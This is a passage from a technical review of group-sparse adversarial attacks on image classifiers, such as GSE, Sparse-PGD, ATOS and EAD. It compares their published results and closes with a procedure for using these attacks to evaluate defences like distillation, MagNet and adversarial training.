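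maximise J(x₀ + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∗ no larger than ρ

where J is the training loss, y the true label and ‖δ‖∗ the nuclear norm. The Frank-Wolfe method solves it without projecting back onto the limit. Each iteration finds the strongest pattern u₁v₁ᵀ in the gradient and moves the perturbation part of the way towards it:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γρ · u₁v₁ᵀ

The new δ is a weighted average of two perturbations that satisfy the limit, so it satisfies the limit too. If δ starts at zero, it is a matrix of rank at most 10 after ten iterations.

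Low rank does not imply sparsity. In a single rank-one pattern, the change in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ, which is zero only if uᵢ or vⱼ is zero. For a 299×299 channel, 598 numbers describe the pattern, but it usually changes all 89,401 entries.

FWnucl, the version used in later comparisons, divides the image into patches and limits the sum of the perturbation's nuclear norms over them. Each iteration adds a pattern only to the patch where the gradient's pattern is strongest. Even so, in untargeted tests by Sadiku and colleagues, successful perturbations changed an average of 460 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. On ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, they changed an average of 13,760 of 50,176 pixels.

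### Regions that grow during the attack

GSE, short for "group-wise sparse and explainable", starts without any groups. Its first phase chooses which pixels to change, using the objective

minimise J(x₀ + δ, t) + μ‖δ‖₂ + Σ λᵢ√|δᵢ|

The square root is very steep near zero and flattens as the change grows, so this penalty removes small changes but hardly shrinks large ones. After a gradient step of size α, the proximal step sets an entry to zero if its change is at most 1.5·a^(2/3), where a = αλᵢ. Unlike EAD's published formula, this threshold includes the step size. An entry just above the threshold keeps two thirds of its change. If a is 0.001, the threshold is 0.015, and a change of 0.1 shrinks only to 0.098. Soft thresholding by 0.015 would shrink it to 0.085.

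The weights λᵢ differ between pixels and change during the attack. After each iteration, GSE marks the changed pixels with ones and blurs the marks with a small Gaussian kernel, which gives a value M for every pixel. It then updates the weights:

- near a changed pixel, where M is above 0, λ becomes λ/(1 + M)
- everywhere else, λ becomes λ/q, with q no larger than 1

Suppose q is 0.9 and M stays at 0.25 for a pixel beside a changed one. After ten iterations, that pixel's threshold has fallen to less than a quarter of its original value, while a distant pixel's threshold has doubled. New changes therefore appear mostly beside existing ones.

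The second phase keeps the selected pixels fixed and drops the square-root penalty. It minimises J(x₀ + δ, t) + μ‖δ‖₂ over those pixels with Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which uses the same kind of momentum as FISTA. This resembles StrAttack's refinement, except that the selection includes every pixel whose λ ended below its starting value, whether or not it changed in the first phase. With a 5×5 kernel, one pixel that changes at the first iteration can add a whole 5×5 block to the selection, so some of the compactness of GSE's regions comes from the kernel rather than the classifier.

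### Placing ready-made shapes

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, fix the number and shape of the changed regions in advance and raise the loss as far as possible within that budget:

maximise J(x + p ⊙ m, y), where m = min(T(v, k), 1) and v contains at most B ones

The array p holds the colour changes, and ⊙ multiplies it entry by entry with the mask m, which is 1 where the attack may change a pixel and 0 elsewhere. The template k is a small grid of zeros and ones, with the ones forming a patch, a heart or a letter. T, a transposed convolution, places a copy of the template at each position marked in the array v. Taking the minimum with 1 keeps the mask's entries from exceeding 1 where copies overlap.

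On a 32×32 image, a 3×3 patch has 30×30 = 900 possible positions. When B = 2, the attack can change at most 18 pixels, or 14 if the patches overlap in a 2×2 square. If the template is a whole row or column, B is the number of rows or columns.

Since v contains only zeros and ones, gradient ascent cannot update it directly. The attack instead keeps a continuous score for each position, updates the scores by gradient ascent and sets v to 1 at the B highest-scoring positions. If the selection stays the same for three iterations and the attack has not succeeded, it draws new random scores. Each iteration also moves p by a fixed step along the sign of the gradient, as in the iterative fast gradient method. One variant updates p only inside the current mask, while the other also updates colours outside it, so that they are already partly optimised if a shape moves there.

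Since the budget is fixed, the result is a robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. These are the figures for networks without adversarial training:

| Dataset and shape | No attack | Sparse-RS | LOAP | Sparse-PGD, inside the mask | Sparse-PGD, all colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row | 93.9 | 22.5 | – | 1.0 | 1.3 |
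| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 93.9 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 93.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 83.0 | 54.8 | – | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 83.0 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 labels, and its results come from 500 images. Sparse-RS is a random search that does not use gradients, and LOAP is a white-box attack that optimises the location of a single patch. Updating only inside the mask worked better in every row of the table. Zhong and Liu still recommend running both variants along with Sparse-RS and counting an image as robust only if all three attacks fail.

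These attacks can change the chosen pixels to any colour, so the shapes are usually visible. With an L∞ limit, the area of the shape matters much more. When the combined attack could change the pixels in a 208-pixel circle by up to 8 levels, 44.2% of ImageNet-100 images were still labelled correctly. Raising the limit to 64 levels reduced this to 8.8%. With a letter "A" covering 1,747 pixels, the figure was 2.0% at 8 levels.

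The tests do not include StrAttack or GSE and do not report clusters, although B limits the number of separate regions when the template is a solid shape. Sparse-PGD is the most suitable of these attacks for answering questions such as "can two stickers of this size fool the classifier?", but it does not find the smallest successful perturbation.

### A smooth count of overlapping windows

ATOS, from *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, slides a window over the image as StrAttack does, but the windows normally overlap. Its objective is

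minimise λ · J(x₀ + δ, t) + λₛ Σ (1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / 2σ²)) + λ∞ · r∞(δ), with every entry of x₀ + δ between 0 and 1

The sum runs over all windows G. Here is the contribution of three groups of four entries, ignoring λₛ, as σ shrinks:

| σ | Active group, every entry 0.1 | Faint group, every entry 0.01 | Inactive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.054 | 0.0006 | 0 |
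| 0.3 | 0.199 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.589 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.075 | 0.971 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 0.0094 | 1.000 | 0.90 | 0 |

When σ is large, the term behaves like a squared L2 penalty, so the active group contributes about 100 times as much as the faint one. When σ is small, both contribute nearly 1 and the inactive group contributes 0, so the sum is close to the number of changed groups. For 4×4 windows and no L∞ term, the recommended starting σ is about 4.8. The attack halves σ after every 200 gradient steps, reaching 0.0094 in the tenth and last stage.

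The gradual decrease in σ matters because the attack also multiplies the term by σ². Each entry is then pulled towards zero by δⱼ · exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / 2σ²), again ignoring λₛ. At σ = 0.6, this pull is 0.095 for each entry in the active group and 0.010 for each in the faint group. At σ = 0.075, it is 0.003 and 0.0097, so the penalty has almost stopped shrinking the active group but is still removing the faint one.

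The pull weakens as an entry approaches zero, so it does not produce exact zeros, just as in ridge regression. ATOS produces them at the end by rounding the perturbation to whole 8-bit levels. It then checks the label again, which the EAD ports and StrAttack's code do not do after rounding. If the attack has failed, ATOS raises λ and restarts from the original image.

Overlapping windows make the penalty favour connected regions. On CIFAR-10, the 4×4 windows move one pixel at a time, so a changed pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows. Changing the pixel next to it activates only 4 more windows, whereas changing a distant pixel activates another 16. StrAttack's non-overlapping tiles do not have this effect.

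The last term, r∞, is a smooth substitute for the largest change. Its gradient divides a fixed total weight among the entries in proportion to exp(p|δᵢ|), with p set to 10,000. An entry whose change is 0.001 smaller than the largest gets about 1/22,000 of the largest entry's weight, so the term acts almost entirely on the few largest changes. The term is meant to replace a preset limit, although the pixel-wise version also used one in its comparison with other attacks.

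### What the user has to choose

| Attack | In place of StrAttack's group penalty | Main choices in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Homotopy | Number of changed groups | Division into groups, ε, limit on new entries per round |
| FWnucl | Limit on the patches' total nuclear norm | Patches, ρ |
| GSE | Square-root penalty that weakens near changed pixels | Kernel, q, μ, length of the first phase |
| Sparse-PGD | At most B copies of a template | Template, B, any L∞ limit |
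| ATOS | Smooth count of overlapping windows | Window and stride, schedule for σ, λₛ, λ∞ |

GSE and ATOS do not require pixels to be divided into separate groups, but they still need tuning. The published ATOS settings vary with the network and the type of attack. Sadiku and colleagues chose GSE's settings by a grid search that minimised the number of changed pixels plus the number of clusters (connected sets of changed pixels), while requiring a 100% success rate. Their formula expresses changed pixels as a share of the image, but their tables give counts, so it is unclear whether changed pixels or clusters had more influence on the search.

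### GSE against earlier attacks

The main comparison by Sadiku and colleagues covers 1,000 images from each dataset, with all nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and ten random ones on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into 16×16 patches and relates them to one another. These are the average-case results:

| Network and attack | Success | Changed pixels | Clusters | L2 |
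|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10), GSE | 100% | 86.3 | 1.76 | 1.13 |
| ResNet20, StrAttack | 100% | 231 | 10.1 | 1.86 |
| ResNet20, FWnucl | 85.8% | 373 | 2.52 | 2.54 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet), GSE | 100% | 12,014 | 14.6 | 2.93 |
| ResNet50, StrAttack | 100% | 15,071 | 18.0 | 3.97 |
| ResNet50, FWnucl | 7.34% | 19,356 | 7.58 | 3.17 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet), GSE | 100% | 2,667 | 7.72 | 2.87 |
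| ViT-B/16, StrAttack | 100% | 8,729 | 17.2 | 3.50 |
| ViT-B/16, FWnucl | 11.2% | 6,002 | 9.73 | 3.51 |

GSE changed fewer pixels than StrAttack, in fewer clusters and with a lower L2, on all three networks. The gap was large on ResNet20 and ViT-B/16 but modest on ResNet50, where GSE changed 20% fewer pixels and both attacks' clusters averaged about 830 pixels. The ResNet50 gap was much wider in untargeted tests on 10,000 images per dataset, where GSE changed 1,629 pixels and StrAttack changed 7,265.

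A low cluster count can be misleading by itself. FWnucl had the fewest clusters on ResNet50, but each covered about 2,500 pixels. Its averages also include only the 7% of attempts that succeeded, which were probably the easier ones. The success rate was low partly because the limit on the nuclear norm was fixed at ρ = 5. A looser limit would have allowed more successes and larger perturbations.

The tuning favoured GSE, because its grid search minimised two of the quantities in the table, while StrAttack used settings that Xu and colleagues had recommended for other networks. StrAttack's 13×13 masks also leave an unpenalised strip at the edge of a 224×224 image, which may have affected its ImageNet results.

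The paper's abstract claims that group-wise sparsity improves by 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet, measured by how many overlapping windows contain a change. The CIFAR-10 figure is the reduction relative to StrAttack (262 windows against 534). The ImageNet figure matches, to within a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction relative to FWnucl on ViT-B/16, where FWnucl succeeded in only 11.2% of attempts. It doesn't match the reductions relative to StrAttack, which are 20% on ResNet50 and 66% on ViT-B/16.

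A smaller comparison on 100 CIFAR-10 images included the homotopy attack and SAPF, a 2020 attack that optimises a binary mask together with the size of the changes. All three attacks succeeded every time. In targeted attacks, they changed nearly the same number of pixels (107 for GSE, 113 for the homotopy attack and 109 for SAPF), but GSE's changes formed 2.6 clusters, compared with 4.3 for the homotopy attack and 4.9 for SAPF. SAPF had the lowest L2 norm, at 0.78 compared with 1.13 for GSE. GSE's main advantage over the other two methods is therefore that its changes are more connected.

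### Do the earlier attacks fail or lose their structure?

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* claims that StrAttack, the homotopy attack, FWnucl and GSE all either have a low success rate or do not always produce structured perturbations. Its tests use every correctly classified CIFAR-10 test image and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. "Hardest label" means the one to which the classifier gives the lowest probability, which is not how Carlini and Wagner define the worst case. The table gives the average number of changed pixels, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

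| Network and case | FWnucl | GSE | ATOS | StrAttack | ATOS with L∞ term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network, untargeted | 139 (78.9%) | 29 (98.6%) | 15 | 170 | 101 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, hardest label | 182 (14.4%) | 75 (98.7%) | 52 | 301 | 172 |
| ResNet152, untargeted | 17,663 (65.5%) | 558 (98.4%) | 666 | 9,324 | 1,342 |
| ResNet152, hardest label | 15,944 (45.3%) | 2,953 (99.6%) | 1,957 | 22,894 (97.9%) | 3,455 |
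| ViT-S/16, untargeted | 16,734 (86.1%) | 374 | 860 | 6,111 | 1,249 |
| ViT-S/16, hardest label | 16,197 (22.5%) | 2,325 (99.7%) | 2,644 | 17,672 | 3,829 |

The claim about success rates holds for FWnucl but not for StrAttack or GSE, neither of which fell below 97.9%. The evidence on the homotopy attack conflicts. It succeeded on only 63% of images in the untargeted CIFAR-10 test and 51% with the hardest label, but Zhu and colleagues reported 100% with a similar network, as did Sadiku and colleagues on ResNet20. The algorithm keeps lowering λ until it succeeds, so a failure means someone stopped it early or set ε too low for that image. In the untargeted ATOS test, the average largest change was 0.029, which suggests a tighter limit than the recommended 0.05. The low rates therefore seem to result from the settings rather than a general weakness of the method.

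The claim about structure has better support in the comparison with StrAttack. A 32×32 image has 625 overlapping 8×8 windows, and with the hardest label StrAttack's changes touched 602 of them, compared with 470 for ATOS with the L∞ term. ATOS also changed fewer pixels than StrAttack in all six cases, and its largest change was smaller. On ViT-S/16, for example, the average largest change in the untargeted test was 0.029 for ATOS and 0.042 for StrAttack.

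ATOS seems less compact than GSE for the number of pixels it changes. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, ATOS touched 146 windows by changing about 15 pixels, while GSE touched 150 by changing about 29. A single square of 15 pixels would touch about 118 windows, well below ATOS's result, and a square of 29 pixels would touch about 153, close to GSE's. The comparison is rough because it uses averages and ignores regions at the border.

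ATOS is also said to change the fewest pixels in most cases, but GSE changed fewer in three of the six. The published tables list the same number for changed pixels and for touched windows in four places, including ATOS's 860 and 2,644 on ViT-S/16. A region away from the border always touches more windows than it has pixels, so at least one number in each pair is probably wrong.

GSE has the stronger published evidence for testers who want a few compact regions and have no fixed budget, because its tests include cluster counts and up to 10,000 images per dataset. ATOS is a good alternative when the largest change must stay small or the results must hold for saved 8-bit images.

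### Vision transformers and adversarially trained networks

GSE and StrAttack both needed to change fewer pixels on a vision transformer than on a ResNet in every comparison in these two papers. With random target labels, GSE changed 2,667 pixels on ViT-B/16 and 12,014 on ResNet50, even though Sadiku and colleagues describe the transformer as the more robust model. This may be because a transformer processes the image in patches, possibly making it more vulnerable to changes confined to a few patches. In an example image for ViT-S/16, even the ATOS variants with no group penalty produced changes that followed the patch grid. But this is one image, and two transformers and two ResNets are too few to separate the effect of architecture from differences in training.

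There is less evidence on adversarially trained networks. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* applies ATOS, StrAttack, GSE and FWnucl to robust versions of two large networks, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, but shows only two photographs, as possible counterfactual explanations, and gives no table of success rates. All of the attacks were visible on these networks. Sparse-PGD has been measured more fully, and training on the same shape helps considerably. Under the combined attack of Zhong and Liu with two 3×3 patches, a network trained on such patches labelled 72.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 1.7% for an ordinary network.

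## Using these attacks to test defences

A defence that works under one norm can leave large gaps under another. Suppose an MNIST network resists every perturbation with an L∞ size of at most 0.3. That limit allows a change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels, which has an L1 size of 235, but excludes a change of 0.31 to a single pixel. A defence that works under an L1 limit can leave similar gaps under L∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so an L1 limit of 12, spread evenly, changes each entry by only about one 8-bit level, whereas a common L∞ limit for such images is eight levels.

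A defence against attacks in one norm usually gives some protection against attacks in another, but only testing can show how much. In 2017 and 2018, researchers used EAD and StrAttack to test several defences that had withstood L2 or L∞ attacks. Most of the results come from small MNIST networks, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They are still worth reading closely because they show how easily researchers can attribute a result to the wrong part of an attack.

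### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation retrains a network on softened probabilities, computed by dividing the logits by a temperature T. At T = 100, for example, a gap of 100 between two logits becomes a gap of 1. Chen and colleagues attacked distilled networks directly at eleven temperatures from 1 to 100. With random target labels, EAD always succeeded and the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. They concluded that both attacks break the defence.

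But neither attack limits the size of the perturbation, so a success rate near 100% is to be expected on almost any classifier. The distortion is more informative:

| Dataset and attack | Measure | T = 1 | T = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 1.938 | 2.300 | 19% |
| MNIST, EAD with L1 rule | L1 | 14.00 | 18.44 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 0.358 | 0.614 | 72% |
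| CIFAR-10, EAD with L1 rule | L1 | 5.60 | 9.84 | 76% |

A high temperature made the networks harder to fool, but not by enough to matter. An L2 distortion of 0.614 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to changing every colour value in the image by less than three of its 256 levels.

The better-known result concerns transfer. Chen and colleagues made adversarial images on an undefended MNIST network and gave them to a distilled one with T = 100, raising the confidence parameter κ in steps of 5. These are the success rates in percent, with EAD's images chosen by the elastic-net rule:

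| κ | Carlini-Wagner, average case | EAD, average case | Carlini-Wagner, worst case | EAD, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 78.1 | 76.3 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| 35 | 84.2 | 87.9 | 30.5 | 47.4 |
| 40 | 87.4 | 95.2 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| 50 | 80.6 | 98.6 | 0.5 | 87.0 |
| 60 | 67.9 | 90.0 | 0 | 13.3 |

At its best κ, EAD had a success rate of 98.6% in the average case and 87% in the worst case, compared with 87.4% and 30.5% for Carlini-Wagner. The iterative fast gradient method stayed below 2%, but that comparison means little because the method has no confidence parameter and the test used the smallest perturbation that fooled the undefended network.

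EAD trailed the Carlini-Wagner attack by 2 to 7 points at κ from 15 to 30 and moved clearly ahead only at 35, just before the Carlini-Wagner attack peaked. Chen and colleagues attribute EAD's lead to its soft thresholding, which they describe as making the Carlini-Wagner attack more robust. That explanation is incomplete, because soft thresholding alone should put EAD ahead at every κ.

The optimisers probably account for much of the gap after that. Chen and colleagues note that when κ is very large, an attack may fail to reach the required margin even on the network it was made for. This counts as a failed transfer. The worst-case column fits this explanation, since attacks should fail on the hardest targets first. Carlini-Wagner's worst-case rate falls from 30.5% to almost nothing between κ = 35 and κ = 50, and EAD's falls similarly between 50 and 60. In the best case, both attacks stay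 at 100% throughout that range.

The distortions also suggest that the Carlini-Wagner runs stopped short of their optimum. At κ = 30, where the average success rates are nearly equal, successful images have a mean L2 of 4.15 for Carlini-Wagner and 3.91 for EAD, even though EAD has an extra penalty. The overlapping version of StrAttack shows the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Running EAD with β = 0 at high κ would separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the penalty, but the published transfer results do not include such a run.

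### The MNIST challenge model

A later experiment comes close to that missing test. Mądry's group had released an adversarially trained MNIST network and invited people to attack it, on condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the condition. They did not use the defended network's gradients. They made images on undefended networks of the same architecture, using either one network or three at once, and tested whether the images transferred. The targeted success rates on 1,000 digits, in percent, were:

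| Attack | Three networks, κ = 10 | κ = 30 | κ = 50 | κ = 70 | One network, κ = 30 | κ = 50 | κ = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.1 | 69.4 | 92.9 | 34.8 | 4.8 | 51.5 | 75.8 |
| EAD, β = 0.0001 | 1.4 | 67.5 | 98.7 | 74.3 | 2.8 | 36.8 | 75.1 |
| EAD, β = 0.001 | 4.8 | 75.5 | 98.6 | 73.0 | 7.5 | 49.8 | 78.0 |
| EAD, β = 0.01 | 27.4 | 85.8 | 98.5 | 67.2 | 32.7 | 67.2 | 82.7 |

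With three source networks and κ at 50 or 70, EAD beats Carlini-Wagner even at the smallest β, and raising β a hundredfold brings no improvement. The L1 penalty therefore cannot explain much of this lead. The optimiser is the more likely cause, because fooling three networks at once by a wide margin is difficult. With one source network, which makes the margin easier to reach, EAD at β = 0.0001 does no better than Carlini-Wagner.

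Elsewhere in the table, a larger β clearly increases transfer success. Sharma and Chen conclude that minimising L1 matters more for transfer than minimising L2, especially when the change has to look small. But κ sets only the margin on the source network, and at a given κ a larger β also produces a larger L2. With one source network at κ = 50, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased success from 36.8% to 67.2% and the mean L2 from 4.76 to 5.40. Interpolating between κ = 50 and κ = 70 suggests that β = 0.0001 would have reached about 50% at an L2 of 5.40, which leaves a little over half of the gain at equal L2. The same calculation for three source networks at κ = 10 leaves almost no gain. These are rough estimates, because the averages cover only the images that transferred, but they show why attacks should be compared at equal distortion as well as at equal κ.

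Sharma and Chen also claim that the images have minimal visual distortion despite their high L∞. Their figures support this only at low success rates. The average MNIST pixel has a brightness of about 0.13, so a whole digit adds up to about 102. The EAD images that reached a 98.5% success rate had a mean L1 of 93, so the attack changed nearly as much brightness as the digit contains. The untargeted pictures they show as evidence use κ = 10, where the mean L1 was 19 and 39.9% of the images transferred. Those pictures look cleaner than their examples from projected gradient descent (PGD, the iterative fast gradient method from a random start), but PGD was allowed to change every pixel by up to 0.8.

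The successful perturbations were far outside the limit of 0.3 that the network was trained for, so they do not contradict any claim about its robustness within that limit. This is less help to someone who wants to use the network, since a real attacker need not stay within the limit.

Widening the limit was also difficult. Sharma and Chen retrained the network with limits from 0.1 to 1. At 0.3, it labelled 98.2% of unaltered digits and 91.1% of attacked ones correctly. At 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, which is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network had evidently learned to label every image "1". From 0.5 upwards, no training method can do much better on attacked digits, because the attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey and make all digits identical. At 0.4, however, rounding each pixel to black or white would undo most of the attack, because most MNIST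 pixels are nearly black or white to begin with. The failure at 0.4 is therefore a weakness of the training procedure, not an unavoidable result of allowing changes of that size.

### StrAttack inside the limit, and its transfer

Xu and colleagues attacked an MNIST network of the same kind but kept the L∞ limit. They used StrAttack's refinement step without the L2 penalty and compared it with the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on 5,000 untargeted images:

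| Attack | Success at ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient | 1% | 2% | 9% | 94% | 654 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ version | 1% | 2% | 10% | 96% | 723 |
| StrAttack | 1% | 2% | 10% | 99% | 279 |

At the trained limit of 0.3, StrAttack did no better than Carlini-Wagner. This is expected, because a sparse pattern is an extra restriction, and a restricted attack cannot beat a perfect unrestricted one within the same limit. Changing about a third of the pixels was enough to fool the network on the images where it could be fooled.

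The last two success columns matter more for the defence because they show a weakness that a test at a single limit would have missed. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 increases every attack's success rate from about 10% to over 90%. The network's robustness therefore ends almost exactly at the limit used in training, even under the norm it was trained for.

Xu and colleagues also measured transfer between ImageNet classifiers. They made 1,000 targeted images on Inception v3 and gave them to six other networks. An image counted as a success if the target label was among the network's five most likely labels, which is easier than making it the top label. The success rates, in percent, were:

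| Attack | Inception v2 | Inception v4 | ResNet50 | ResNet152 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 25 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 15 |
| StrAttack | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 25 |

With 1,000 images per attack and rates around 25%, a difference of less than about four points could easily be chance. StrAttack leads Carlini-Wagner by two or three points on the first four networks and by ten or eleven on the two DenseNets, so only the DenseNet results give real evidence of better transfer. The comparison also lists no distortions. In the main ImageNet experiment, StrAttack had the higher L2, and larger perturbations tend to transfer better regardless of the attack.

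### MagNet

MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, filters a classifier's input without changing the classifier. It uses auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. A detector rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. If the image passes, a reformer sends the rebuilt version to the classifier. Rebuilding is meant to remove any perturbation.

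*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* tests MagNet against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The attacker makes untargeted adversarial images using the undefended classifier. An image succeeds if it passes MagNet's detector and the classifier still gets it wrong after MagNet reconstructs it. The tests used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and a range of κ values. On MNIST, the best success rate was 10% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 90.2% for EAD. On CIFAR-10, the best rates were 52% and 79.8%, respectively.

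EAD usually worked best at κ = 15. Below that, the perturbations are small enough for the reformer to correct most images. At high κ, they are large enough for the detector to detect. At intermediate κ, they are too large for the reformer to correct but still small enough to pass the detector.

Two changes made MagNet stronger against the Carlini-Wagner attack. One added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities before and after rebuilding. The other widened the auto-encoders from 3 filters per layer to 256. Here are EAD's best success rates in percent under the elastic-net rule:

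| Version of MagNet | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, default | 46.2 | 87.8 | 90.2 |
| MNIST, extra detectors | 7.5 | 34.0 | 55.6 |
| MNIST, wider auto-encoders | 31.2 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| MNIST, both changes | 1.9 | 39.5 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, default | 69.2 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, wider auto-encoders | 55.6 | 72.0 | 91.5 |

The fourth row shows that running EAD at a single setting can make a defence look much stronger than it is. With the two changes together, only 1.9% of images get through at β = 0.001, the value from the original EAD experiments, but almost two thirds get through at β = 0.1. Widening the auto-encoders helped the attacker at β = 0.1 on both datasets. Training them to minimise absolute instead of squared error did not stop EAD either.

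The size of the successful perturbations is unclear. For EAD on MNIST at β = 0.05, the published averages are an L1 of 0.266 and an L2 of 2.730, which is impossible because L1 is never smaller than L2. On CIFAR-10, where the published figures are possible, the more successful attack again made much larger changes by one measure. EAD's most successful setting had over six times the L2 of Carlini-Wagner's attack (0.805 against 0.126), with a somewhat lower L1.

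The version of MagNet tested here was newly trained and may have been weaker than the original, since it did not match the effectiveness Meng and Chen had reported, even with their published settings. But MagNet was already known to be vulnerable, because Carlini and Wagner had defeated it with an attack adapted to its auto-encoder. The EAD result shows that the attacker did not need to know about the defence. The plain Carlini-Wagner attack had a low success rate, but changing the norm was enough to get past MagNet. Surviving an attacker who is unaware of the defence is therefore only a weak test.

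### Training on L1 or structured examples

If EAD finds perturbations that other attacks miss, training on them might close the gap. Chen and colleagues tried this on MNIST. They attacked 1,000 training digits towards every wrong label, added the 9,000 resulting images to the training set with their correct labels, and retrained the network. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 99% or higher. These are the mean distortions needed to fool the retrained networks with random targets:

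| Images added to training | L2 needed by Carlini-Wagner | L1 needed by EAD (L1 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.972 | 14.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.470 | 15.49 |
| EAD (L1 rule) | 2.468 | 17.04 |
| Both | 2.513 | 16.83 |

Training on EAD images raised the L1 distortion needed to fool the network by 21%, twice as much as training on Carlini-Wagner images, and gave the same protection under L2. This is reasonable evidence for including L1 examples in training, but the evidence for combining the two kinds is much weaker. The combination raised the L2 distortion needed by less than 2% over either kind alone and slightly lowered the L1 distortion EAD needed. It also used 18,000 added images instead of 9,000, and no comparison was run with 18,000 of one kind.

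Both attacks still succeeded every time. One reason may be that the added images were fixed in advance, so the network learned to resist attacks on an earlier version of itself. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training generates new attacks against the current network throughout training. EAD is too slow for this because it computes 9,000 gradients per image, while the PGD attack used to train the MNIST challenge model computes only 40.

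*Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) deals with perturbations that share a structure across many samples. The method stacks the perturbations of m samples as the rows of a matrix, and its group-sparse penalty adds up the L2 lengths of the columns. Each group is therefore one feature, such as a pixel, across all the samples. If an attack changes one pixel by 0.3 in each of two images, the penalty is 0.42 when it is the same pixel in both and 0.6 when it is not. StrAttack's groups are neighbouring pixels within one image, and it chooses them separately for every image, so the paper addresses a different kind of perturbation even though its title suggests a defence against StrAttack.

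Farnia and colleagues were addressing different problems, such as gene-expression data in which a change of cell type shifts the values of a small set of genes in every sample. Their method also covers identical perturbations for all samples and low-rank sets of perturbations. Training on patches is a better option for defending an image classifier against changes to a few regions. Zhong and Liu found it effective against patches of the same shape.

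### Is EAD still a sufficient test?

Testing a defence with EAD alone is no longer sufficient. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where it failed, and EAD's limit can be loose. On the undefended MNIST network of Chen and colleagues, the L1 rule gives a mean L1 of 14.11 at β = 0.001 and 11.59 at β = 0.05. The first result would seem to support a claim that the network resists perturbations with an L1 of up to 12, and the second would undermine it.

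Most later L1 attacks fix a limit on L1 and try to maximise the loss within it, as PGD does under L∞. Choosing the step is difficult because the steepest step under L1 changes only the entry with the largest gradient, which makes progress slow. SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, instead changes the small share of entries with the largest gradients by equal amounts, then projects the result back onto the L1 limit. A 1% share is about 31 entries of a CIFAR-10 image.

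L1-APGD, which Croce and Hein published in 2021, corrects a flaw in that projection. Suppose the L1 limit is 0.4 and a step would raise two pixels by 0.6 and 0.4, but the first can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches white. Projecting onto the L1 limit gives changes of 0.3 and 0.1. Clipping the first pixel then leaves 0.1 and 0.1, so half of the permitted change goes unused. The nearest point that satisfies both conditions is 0.1 and 0.3, which uses the full 0.4. L1-APGD computes this point exactly, and it also adjusts its step size and the number of entries it changes during the attack. The L1 version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs little tuning, combines L1-APGD with a minimum-distortion attack and a random search that uses no gradients.

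*AttackBench* ranks APGD and PDPGD highest for L1, which supports using these newer methods as the main test. EAD is still useful as a second test, though it should not be the only evidence that a defence works. It searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, so one run gives results for every L1 limit. The MagNet case also shows that its few large changes can get past filters that stop fainter ones.

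### Running and reporting an EAD test

The following procedure avoids the main problems in the early studies:

1. State which norms and limits the defence is supposed to withstand, and what the attacker knows. Report results outside those limits separately, as a measure of how far the protection extends.
2. Attack the complete system, including any detector or filter, with an attack that takes each part into account. Transfer from an undefended network can be an additional test but not a substitute.
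3. Use the L1 rule with κ = 0 and at least three values of β spread over a factor of 100. Round the results to 8-bit levels, check the labels again, and keep the successful image with the lowest L1 from all the runs.
4. Report the share of test images that the system still labels correctly at several L1 limits. An image that it got wrong before the attack counts as wrong at every limit.
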